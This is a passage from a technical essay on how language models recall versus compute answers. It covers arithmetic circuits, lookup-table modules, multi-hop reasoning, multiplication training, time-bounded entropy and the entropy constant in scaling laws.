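Chen and colleagues also tested whether the most frequent rows are the most valuable. In one layer, rows looked up over 1,000 times in a sample of 115 million tokens accounted for 32% of the lookups for two-token phrases, but less than 4% of the estimated effect on the network. Rows that were never looked up in the sample accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the effect. Frequent rows mostly hold function words and common phrases, for which the gate is nearly closed. When the model was asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, for example, the gate had its lowest value at the first word of the title and its highest values on the pieces of the second. With the tables compressed to about one bit per number, the model answered "Ellen Gilchrist" instead of "Anthony Burgess". So frequency is a good guide to what is worth storing only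 among answers that the rest of the network can't supply.

One network can also reuse what another has stored. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a 0.7-billion-parameter network benefited from a table trained as part of a 7-billion-parameter network. Using single tokens as keys gave no benefit, which suggests that the benefit came from stored phrases.

Lookup tables do not always help. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, Logos and Praxis, in which the gates had almost closed by the end of training, so the developer removed tables of 1.8 and 0.6 billion parameters with almost no loss in performance. It attributes this to earlier layers that already combined neighbouring tokens, which left the tables little to add besides noise. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) found that in an image generator most of the effect came from the extra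 path through the network, and only a little from the contents of the table.

The short keys also limit what such tables can store. Longer keys are more specific but recur less often, and Cheng and colleagues got slightly worse results when they gave part of a fixed budget to four-token keys. *Lngram* (2026) likewise got its best average result with two- and three-part keys together. Two eight-digit numbers and a multiplication sign do not fit into three tokens, so many different multiplications end in the same three tokens and retrieve the same row. The table can supply information about "Princess of Wales", but the layers still have to compute the answer to a long multiplication.

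## What trained models recall and what they compute

A correct answer does not show how the network produced it. If a model completes "7 × 8 =" with "56", it may have recalled a line that appears on thousands of web pages, calculated the answer, or done some of each. To find out, researchers mainly either ask questions whose answers cannot have been in the training text, or change numbers inside the network during a forward pass and see which changes make the answer wrong.

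### Partial rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used the second method on four open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

The researchers first ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the network's internal values. They then copied these values, one component at a time, into the run on "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if the copy made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the first problem's answer, 38, more likely. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, only a few attention heads mattered, and these just carried the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From about layer 16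 of 32 onwards, the small networks that process each position separately built up the answer there. The components that mattered kept 96% of the model's performance when the researchers set all the others to their average values.

In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) are enough for each of the four operations. Most respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as the first number being even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such patterns, although the researchers had compiled the list of patterns by eye.

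No single rule gives the answer, but a few rules together can. Suppose that three rules respond to "226 − 68 =" and that each adds one point to the score of every number it fits:

| Rule | 155 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

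Only 158 fits all three rules. Each rule also helps with thousands of other subtractions, so the network can solve this one even if it never appeared in training. One extra point multiplies a number's probability by only about 2.7, but a real network adds up contributions from many more neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the rules produce the answers by switching off the neurons that implement them. Switching off the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The researchers also tested Pythia, a model whose developers published snapshots from its training. In every snapshot they tested, accuracy fell close to zero when they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the problem, so the rules did not replace some earlier method.

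Nikankin and colleagues place this mechanism between memorization and a real algorithm, because the network has memorized the rules but not the individual answers. It probably learns rules because each one lowers the loss on thousands of problems at once, while a stored sum helps with only one. The network has enough room to store the sums instead. There are about half a million sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000, and at 2 bits per parameter a table of them would take 2.5 million parameters, a tiny part of an 8-billion-parameter network.

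The rules do not always produce the right answer together. A comparison of 50 problems the model got right and 50 it got wrong found that, on average, more rules matched the problems it got wrong, but those rules raised the correct answer's score slightly less. This suggests that the model has enough rules but that some respond too weakly or miss cases they should cover. The evidence for that explanation is thin because the comparison covered only 100 problems and the difference was slight.

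### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total that ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The rough path can be off by up to four without changing the answer. The other path needs a table of only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, while a table of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000.

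The network uses the same table entry in texts that contain no visible addition. In a list of astronomical observations, one observation began at minute 6, and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The entry for "6 plus 9" helped the model predict that this observation would end at minute 45. The entry was also active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year equals the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. If the model had simply recalled the year of that volume, swapping a digit sum would not have changed it in this way.

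When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Its training text contains many such explanations, so it can produce one regardless of what its layers did. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it recalled and what it computed.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which records both the number's size and its position on one or more circles. The models add two numbers using a method the researchers call the Clock algorithm. On a clock face with ten marks, for example, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 marks stops at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

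Nikankin and colleagues regard such circular representations as only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may describe the same network at different levels of detail, since a neuron could respond to results ending in 5 by detecting their position on the circle. The accounts still differ on how orderly the whole process is.

The circles also appear outside arithmetic. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, examines how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. In one forward pass, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire suggests that the model reuses its mechanism for adding numbers, even though there are only 12 months and a network could easily have stored every answer to such questions.

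A learned shortcut can also fail predictably. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied models that write a sum from its first digit to its last. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The models use only the next column to predict a carry, but here the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. For two numbers with random digits, the next column leaves the carry undecided 10% of the time. For four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, so the carry is undecided whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues found that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer lists. Fixed-depth circuits can add numbers of any length, so these errors come from the method the models learned, not from a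 lack of layers.

### When the correct answer is an unlikely text

If a network carried out a procedure exactly, its accuracy would not depend on whether the correct output was a likely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of autoregression* (2024) on five models, including GPT-4, and eleven tasks, and found a large difference. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

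A natural explanation for the gap between likely and unlikely sentences is that the network combines an unreliable computation with its expectations about which words are likely. Suppose its decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by three to one, but the wrong word is ten times as common in that context. The network then favours the wrong word by ten to three. If the decoding favoured the right word by a thousand to one, the network would still favour it by a hundred to one. Serial depth cannot explain the gap, because decoding takes the same steps whether the sentence is likely or unlikely.

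The computation may be only slightly unreliable. If a message has 60 letters, only perfect solutions count, and errors on different letters are independent, then a score of 13% corresponds to an error rate of 3.3% per letter, and a score of 51% to 1.1%.

The models also did better on common procedures than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 could convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but did poorly on a similar formula with no special use. It also handled a shift of 13 places much better than a shift of 12, and the shift of 13 is over a hundred times as common on the web. A network that had learned to count along the alphabet should manage any shift. GPT-4 seems more likely to have stored a table of 26 letter pairs for the popular shift and to use something less reliable for the others. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for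 the models, not impossible, and they mostly used plain prompts that did not ask for written steps.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. OpenAI released this model in September 2024 and had trained it to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that a model reads back before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely ones. It also wrote more intermediate tokens when the answer was unlikely. It was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word (99.9%) as from the first (100%), but it used far more tokens for the second-letter version.

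The preference for common procedures had become harder to see in o1-preview, which did about as well on the rare versions of the original tests as on the common ones. The difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, so improved accuracy can hide the preference without removing its cause. For example, when every word in a list began with *i*, the model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

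Evidence about newer models is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for writing better task instructions, and the method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the new instructions explain what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. That would mean the models could follow the general procedure but did not do so reliably from a plain request. The instructions also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting. But for a shift of 10 they raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B and lowered that of GPT-4o, so the exact wording also matters. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, and the experiment varied how common the shift was, not how likely the message was.

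*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates the expectations by giving small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asking which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. The strings hide no message, so all 26 answers are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

### Two facts in one forward pass

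Many questions require two facts, where the first tells you which second fact to look up. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Games that year. The model has to answer immediately, without first writing "1984".

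A right answer to this question is weak evidence that the model computed it. Many pages mention Johansson and the United States together, and the United States is a good guess when a question about an American actress asks for a country. Yang and colleagues therefore drop every question whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

It is hard to be sure that a corpus of trillions of tokens doesn't already contain the answer to a question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that appear nowhere outside the experiment. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Suppose a model learns that an invented woman was born in Lisbon, and then has to name her country of birth. It has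 never seen her name next to "Portugal", so accuracy well above chance on such questions means that it linked her to Lisbon and Lisbon to Portugal within one forward pass.

The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. It may depend more on which layers store the facts than on the number of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and two lookups in a row need only a few, so the model has enough depth. Suppose the network finds the woman's birthplace in layer 20 but stores the facts about that town in layer 15. By the time the name of the town is available, the computation has already passed the layer with the second fact.

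The network may have to store a fact twice, once in an early layer and once in a late one, to use it as both a first and a second step. Training on ordinary text encourages this somewhat for Lisbon, which appears in many kinds of sentences, but a brief round of training on one invented statement encourages it very little. The third fact in a three-step question would have to be stored in a still later layer. Nobody has confirmed that this causes the failure. A related suggestion is that the linking item, here the town, has to occur in many other facts before a network can use it to connect two of them.

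Earlier measurements of what happens inside models fit this picture. There was substantial evidence that models take the first step, and it was stronger for larger models. The evidence for the second step was only moderate and did not improve with size. Larger networks are better at finding the intermediate answer, but they may still find it too late to use in the second step.

The early tests could therefore overstate or understate how well models combine facts. Models could answer questions about famous people correctly without combining anything, and testing them on facts learned from a few artificial sentences can make them look worse at combining facts than they are with ordinary knowledge.

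Tracing the intermediate answer directly avoids some of these problems. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman in the 30th week of pregnancy with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked for one other symptom to check, it chose visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the network represented it internally. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts. If the model had relied only on a direct association between headaches and visual disturbances, its answer would not have changed.

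The same model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its internal representation of 4 + 5 pushes it to write 9 and, when the context shows that a multiplication follows, also passes the 9 on to the next step. The second effect is stronger here. These case studies cover short problems, so they show that a forward pass can contain two dependent steps but not the maximum number.

### The same network, trained in two ways

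Multiplication is the best-studied case of an operation that transformers could do but often fail to learn. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The training set had 80,800 problems, about 0.1% of the 81 million possible pairs, so the networks could not have answered the 1,000 test problems from memory.

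A two-layer network with ordinary training got about 1% of the products completely right. It reached this level after 13 passes through the data and was no better after 60. A 12-layer network also got about 1%.

The researchers then trained a two-layer network on the same problems, at first with the written working between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of the working, until only the question and answer remained. This network got 100% of the test problems right. It had the same architecture as the network that had failed, so two layers are enough for these problems, and the first network's failure came from its training.

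The written working can be replaced with a smaller hint. In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on a running total. Bai and colleagues write the digits of the two numbers as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, from right to left. The total for column k is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The last digit of this total is the answer's digit in column k, and the rest is the carry. For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The third gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. The researchers added a training penalty for failing to represent these totals internally. A two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without writing out any intermediate steps.

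In the successful network, attention in the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the current column. The network writes the answer from right to left, running one forward pass per digit, so it can also read the digits it has already written. Four-digit multiplication in this format therefore takes several passes, each through only two layers.

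With ordinary training, the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. The last digits depend on few products of digit pairs, and the first can usually be estimated from the sizes of the two numbers. A middle digit depends on many of these products. If the digits are random and a network has all but one of the products for a column, it still has about 3.0 bits of uncertainty about the digit, compared with 3.3 bits for a blind guess. Small training steps therefore barely improve the prediction until the method is nearly complete. Hints about the totals give the network something to improve before then.

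The experiment does not rule out that size can help. Bai and colleagues cite a network with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1% for their 12-layer network. They treat the 95% as a plateau, but it suggests that a much larger network, or different data, can learn most of the method without special hints.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the usual explanation of why multiplication is hard. It argues that the digits needed for each column are far apart only because text puts them in a single line. If the products of all pairs of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But that network applies a local rule repeatedly, so, unlike a forward pass, it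 isn't limited to a fixed number of steps. Neither explanation attributes the difficulty to a shortage of layers.

### Telling a failure of training from a limit of depth

A network that solves a task has enough layers for it, but a network that fails may also have enough, because training it differently might work. Before the experiments of Bai and colleagues, it would have been reasonable to take the 1% score as a sign that two layers were too few.

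Long chains of dependent steps are the more likely place to find a real limit of depth, because no training method can give a network more layers. The following comparisons would help to distinguish the two causes:

| Change to the experiment | Result if training is the problem | Result if depth is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, with hints about the intermediate results | Accuracy can rise to nearly 100% | Accuracy stays low beyond some length |
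| Same training, with more layers | Little or no improvement | The longest solvable chain gets longer |
| Same number of parameters, in a deeper and narrower network | No consistent advantage | The deeper network solves longer chains |
| Same network, with longer chains | No particular link between the point of failure and the number of layers | Accuracy collapses at a length that depends on the number of layers |

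Bai and colleagues tested the first two rows, and both results suggest that training is the cause. The third row is needed because adding layers normally adds parameters, so a deeper network may do better simply because it can store more. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because deep, narrow networks can be harder to train.

If the chain uses well-known facts, the network may have stored the final answer. Printing new random lookup tables in each prompt prevents this. The steps should also be hard to merge. Each extra layer could double the longest list a network can handle for the shuffled cups, but should add only about one step for the chain of lookups in the unfavourable reading order. An experimenter who expects one pattern and sees the other might wrongly conclude that depth plays no part.

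By these standards, most of the failures described so far are failures of training. The models that look only one column ahead have enough layers to compute the carries in ordinary sums. Decoding an unlikely sentence takes no more depth than decoding a likely one, and combining two invented facts takes no more lookups than combining an invented fact with a real one. Evidence for a depth limit would be, for example, a 26-layer network that follows chains of 20 lookups but fails at 40 even with hints about every intermediate result, and a 52-layer network of the same size and training that succeeds at 40.

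## What a limited predictor should say when it cannot find the answer

A network that runs out of layers before finishing a calculation still has to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. Under cross-entropy loss, it does best by ruling out the answers it can and dividing the probability among the rest.

### Searching for a factor of 8,633

In the earlier example of the teacher's product, the text "the smaller prime factor of 8,633 is" should continue with 89. The smaller factor cannot exceed the square root of 8,633, which is just under 93, and there are 24 primes below that. Because 8,633 ends in 3, neither 2 nor 5 divides it, which leaves 22 candidates. The table assumes that the predictor treats them as equally likely.

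| Work done | Candidates left | Probability of 89 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the last digit | 22 | 4.5% | 4.5 bits |
| Also divide by 3, 7, 11 and 13 | 18 | 5.6% | 4.2 bits |
| Factor the number completely | 1 | 100% | 0 bits |

The four divisions save only 0.3 bits here because each leaves a remainder. Averaged over many products for which all 22 candidates are equally common, they save about one bit, since they find the factor in 4 cases out of 22.

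If a predictor has 18 equally likely candidates left, logarithmic loss makes an even spread of probability the best choice, with an average loss of 4.2 bits. Giving one candidate 90% and splitting the rest evenly would raise the average loss to 7.0 bits. Under a scoring rule that counted only right and wrong answers, favouring one candidate would not lower the score, because any guess is right one time in 18.

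The number 8,633 has only one smaller prime factor, so the 5.6% is not a fact about that number. It describes all the prompts after which the predictor's calculation ends in the same state. If s is that state, the lowest average loss comes from

$$q^*(w\mid s)=\mathbb E\big[\,p(w\mid X)\;\big|\;s(X)=s\,\big],$$

which is the average of the true next-token distributions over every context X that leads to s. Each of those distributions puts all its probability on one factor, but the factors differ, so the average is spread out. Training needs no special signal to produce this spread. When prompts with different answers lead to the same state, each answer raises its own probability in proportion to how often it occurs.

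The equal odds are a simplification. Among products of two primes of about this size, a smaller factor of 17 is nearly four times as common as 89. A predictor that used those odds would give 89 a probability of only about 3% and lose 5.1 bits on this prompt, though it would do better on average. A predictor that has learned that this teacher uses only two-digit primes can replace the search with one division. The larger factor is then at most 97, so the smaller is at least 8,633 ÷ 97 = 89. The smaller factor also can't exceed the square root of 8,633, which is just under 93, and 89 is the only prime in that range.

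When a model writes text, it usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities. With 18 equally likely candidates, it writes a wrong factor 17 times out of 18, and a wrong answer such as "43" looks as definite as the correct "89". If each digit is a separate token, the 8 adds 3.2 bits of loss and the 9 adds only 1 bit, because 83 is the only other candidate that starts with 8.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

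The loss on 8,633 depends on how much work the predictor can do, and so does time-bounded entropy, the measure from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* introduced earlier. For the exact definition, let X be a whole dataset, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can do two things within T steps: compute the probability of any given dataset, and generate a random dataset with those probabilities. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total description:

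$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},\qquad S_T=|P^*|,\qquad H_T=\mathbb E\big[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a predictor with this much time. S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the same predictor can extract. A dataset of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a short program can give every outcome the same probability. A dataset that repeats 01 has little of either.

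Suppose the teacher's exercises fill a million lines, each with one of the 210 possible products followed by its factors. A program with enough time can find the factors by division, which takes a few lines of code. If it has too little time, it can instead store a table of the 210 products and their factors, which takes a few thousand bits and saves several bits on each line. The table raises the epiplexity slightly and lowers the time-bounded entropy by millions of bits. If every line had a new product, the table would be as long as the data it was meant to compress, and the best program would leave the factors unpredicted.

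In the paper's experiments, the time limit T covers training as well as prediction, so it isn't a limit on a single forward pass. An earlier measure, V-entropy, can limit prediction time alone, which is closer to the question here, but it does not measure the structure separately.

### Pseudorandom text

A pseudorandom generator shows how far time-bounded entropy can exceed true entropy. If it turns a seed of k bits into an output of n bits, efficient tests can distinguish the output from coin flips by at most a negligible margin ε. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this property is equivalent to unpredictability, meaning that no efficient method can guess the next bit noticeably better than by flipping a coin. Such generators exist if one-way functions do, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Software routinely uses generators that people believe are good. The machine-learning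 library JAX, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

Take a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million. The seed determines the whole output, so the true entropy is at most 256 bits. An ideal predictor would run the generator on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and drop those that disagreed with the output so far. Soon after the first 256 bits, usually only one seed would be left, and the remaining bits would cost nothing. For predictors limited to polynomial time, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that

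$$n-2-n\varepsilon\;<\;H_{\text{poly}}\;\le\;n+c,\qquad S_{\text{poly}}\;\le\;c+n\varepsilon$$

for a fixed constant c. The predictor loses about a million bits on an output with at most 256 bits of entropy, and there is almost no structure for it to learn. Knowing the generator's source code doesn't help, because the seed is the only secret.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test. To save at least t bits on a string, a predictor must give it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. Checking whether the predictor saves at least t bits is an efficient test, so the generator's output passes it with probability at most 2^−t + ε. For example, the predictor saves ten bits or more on at most about one in a thousand outputs. Adding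 up these probabilities for every t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most about one bit plus nε.

The same paper reports experiments on cellular automata, where part of the result can be predictable. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. The starting row determines the answer, so the answer's true entropy is zero. The models soon predicted the result perfectly under Rule 15, whose behaviour is periodic, but made no progress under Rule 30. Under Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the computation increased. All three rules are equally short, with eight cases each. The failure on Rule 30 shows only that these networks found no pattern in its output, not that the output is pseudorandom.

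Another experiment is closer to the search for a factor. The researchers ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row, which left 2^h possible starting rows. The models' total loss on the result eventually fell to h bits, the true entropy, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as expected if a model goes through all 2^h candidates and eliminates those that do not fit the cells it has already seen.

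### Estimates for text

Nobody can search all programs, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses neural networks and counts time in arithmetic operations. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and evaluating it takes 2N per token. The paper estimates time-bounded entropy by multiplying the loss on text outside the training set by the size of the dataset.

The estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss on five successive tokens were 5, 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 2 bits, and the final loss were 2 bits, the area would be 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 4.7 bits. The loss never falls on coin flips and falls at once on a simple pattern, so the area is small for both. Counting the bits in the stored parameters would give a far higher estimate, especially for a large network trained on little data.

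The area is only a rough estimate, because the argument for it does not guarantee that a program both this short and this fast exists. A second method encodes the network explicitly by recording how it learns from another network, and takes two to ten times as long to run. The rough estimates were usually several times higher than the explicit ones, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

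With networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was effectively random to the networks. Epiplexity was also a tiny part of the total information in text, so most of that information is effectively random to networks of this size too.

That share changes slowly as computation increases. Under the paper's formula, with exponents from the 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times as much computation raises the epiplexity of a large dataset by about 55% and removes about 15% of the time-bounded entropy above the fitted constant. The formula treats that constant as entropy that no amount of computation can remove.

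### Passing every small test

A predictor with 18 candidates for the factor of 8,633 and a predictor that outputs coin flips in place of pseudorandom bits both fall short of the ideal, but an efficient test can detect only the first failure. Dividing 8,633 by the proposed factor rules out 17 of the 18 candidates. No efficient test can distinguish the coin flips from the pseudorandom bits, even though the second predictor's excess loss is enormous.

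Cao and Vempala define such a test as a distinguisher, which reads the text so far and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's tokens and on real ones, averaged over positions in the text. The model is ε-indistinguishable from the text if no distinguisher of a given size has an advantage above ε.

As described earlier, their theorem says that minimizing next-token loss leads to a model of this kind. For distinguishers with at most d units and a running time of at most τ, the model has

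$$\text{size } O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^4}(d+k)\right).$$

Halving ε makes the size bound 16 times as large, and the bound doesn't depend on the document's length. The running time bound, given earlier, is exponential in k and proportional to τ.

The proof shows that any successful test can be used to improve the model. If a test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones by a margin α, multiplying the probability of every flagged continuation by e^−α and rescaling the rest lowers the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token. With two symbols, k = 20 and a margin of at least 0.1, each improvement lowers the loss by at least 0.000125 nats per token. The loss starts at no more than 0.69 nats per token and cannot go below zero, so at most about 5,500 such improvements are possible.

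Each improvement also makes the network only slightly larger. So if the best network of one size has only slightly lower loss than the best network of the next smaller size, no test of the given kind can distinguish the smaller network's text from human text by more than ε, because such a test could have been used to lower the loss further. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a range wide enough that comparing two sizes suffices at least 90% of the time, without anyone having to identify the tests.

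The running time is long because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are ten billion continuations of two tokens. Each improvement requires running the previous network on every continuation, so the running times multiply. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for texts such as products followed by their factors, but point out that the sum may be fast to compute for other texts.

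The theorem covers recurrent networks that can take as many steps as they need before each token, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a given size. It doesn't apply to a single pass through a transformer. A more general bound in the same paper holds for any model. If the excess loss is δ nats per token, no test of k tokens can have an advantage above √(kδ/2). The corrected fit for a 70-billion-parameter model gave an excess of about 0.16 nats over the constant. Even if the constant is the true entropy, a ten-token test could have an advantage of up to 0.89, and for 13 tokens or more the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the advantage.

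### Four kinds of prediction

When the preceding text fully determines the next token, the ideal predictor has no loss. What a bounded predictor does with such a token falls into one of four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Where the probability goes | What would lower the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed exactly | the month six months after August | nearly all on February | almost nothing left to gain |
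| Recalled | the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which many web pages print | nearly all on the correct digits | almost nothing left to gain |
| Narrowed but not settled | the smaller factor of 8,633 after four divisions | 18 primes | more computation, a little at a time |
| Indistinguishable from noise | the SHA-256 hash of a long document printed just above it | all 16 hexadecimal digits equally | all or nearly all of the calculation |

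Whether a predictor can recall an answer, compute it, or only narrow it down depends on the predictor as well as the text. A network that can do all the divisions in one pass can compute the factors of 8,633, while one whose training text often contained "8,633 = 89 × 97" can recall them. Because storage and computation are both limited, the same network may recall the factors of one number but only narrow down those of another.

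A network may also be able to predict some parts of an answer but not others. Like the small networks that learned only the outer digits of a product, a network that cannot compute 12,345,678 × 87,654,321 (which is 1,082,152,022,374,638) can still predict the first few digits, the last digit and the length, and spread its probability almost evenly over the middle digits. The number it then writes has the right length and a plausible beginning and end, but is almost certainly wrong.

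The last two kinds differ in whether partial work improves the prediction. Each division rules out one candidate for the factor, so a slightly better network gets a slightly lower loss, and training can build on that improvement. As far as anyone knows, computing only the first half of a hash's 64 rounds barely helps to predict the final digits.

Many tokens belong to none of these kinds, because the preceding text does not determine them. People continue "The food was" in different ways, so even the ideal predictor spreads its probability over several words. A limited network can spread its probability in the same way because it cannot compute an answer that the text does determine. If a page ends with 64 hexadecimal digits, a network that cannot compute the page's hash should give all 16 possible values of each digit the same probability, whether the digits are the hash or the result of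 coin flips.

### The constant in scaling laws

The same ambiguity affects the constant in scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from a network's size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described how loss falls as a power of size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit of 2022 had the form

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and A, B, α, β and E are constants chosen to fit the measured losses. With unlimited N and D, only E remains, the constant of 1.69 nats per token that the corrected fit raised to 1.82.

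Many papers simply take E to be the entropy of the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) defines it that way, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, uses the fitted constant as its estimate of the true entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) correctly identifies the loss of the best possible predictor with the entropy of the next token given its context. As explained earlier, though, a fit only measures the limit that one family of networks approaches, which is

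$$E_{\text{fit}}\approx H+\Delta .$$

H is the true entropy, and Δ is the excess loss that remains however large the networks in that family become.

Suppose two collections of web pages have 1,000 tokens of ordinary text per page. Each page in the first collection ends with 64 random hexadecimal digits, while each page in the second ends with the SHA-256 hash of that text, also written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The text determines the hash, so the true entropy of the second collection is lower by 256 bits per page, or about a quarter of a bit per token. If none of the fitted networks can compute the hash or find any pattern in it, they all have the same losses on both collections. The fits then give the same E, which is right for the first collection and too high for the second. Using more such networks or a better curve would not help, because the losses would still be the same for both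 collections.

Real web pages contain far fewer hashes than this, and nobody has measured how much of their apparent entropy comes from long calculations. Some of that entropy should appear in the term for network size rather than in the constant, because larger networks usually have more layers and can finish longer calculations. Δ includes only the part that no network in the family can compute. A fit could also miss structure that networks only begin to learn at sizes larger than any in the data.

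Even apart from this ambiguity, estimates of the constant remain rough. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared 77 public model checkpoints and 98 small character-level models on web text from August 2026, which most of the public models probably did not see in training. They used a constant of 0.46 bits per byte (0.317 nats) and repeated their fits with values between 0.38 and 0.48 bits. Across that range, a model with a loss of 0.55 bits per byte would be between 0.07 and 0.17 bits above the supposed ideal, a difference of more than a factor of two. These figures are per byte and for different text, so they are not directly comparable with Hoffmann and colleagues' constant per token.

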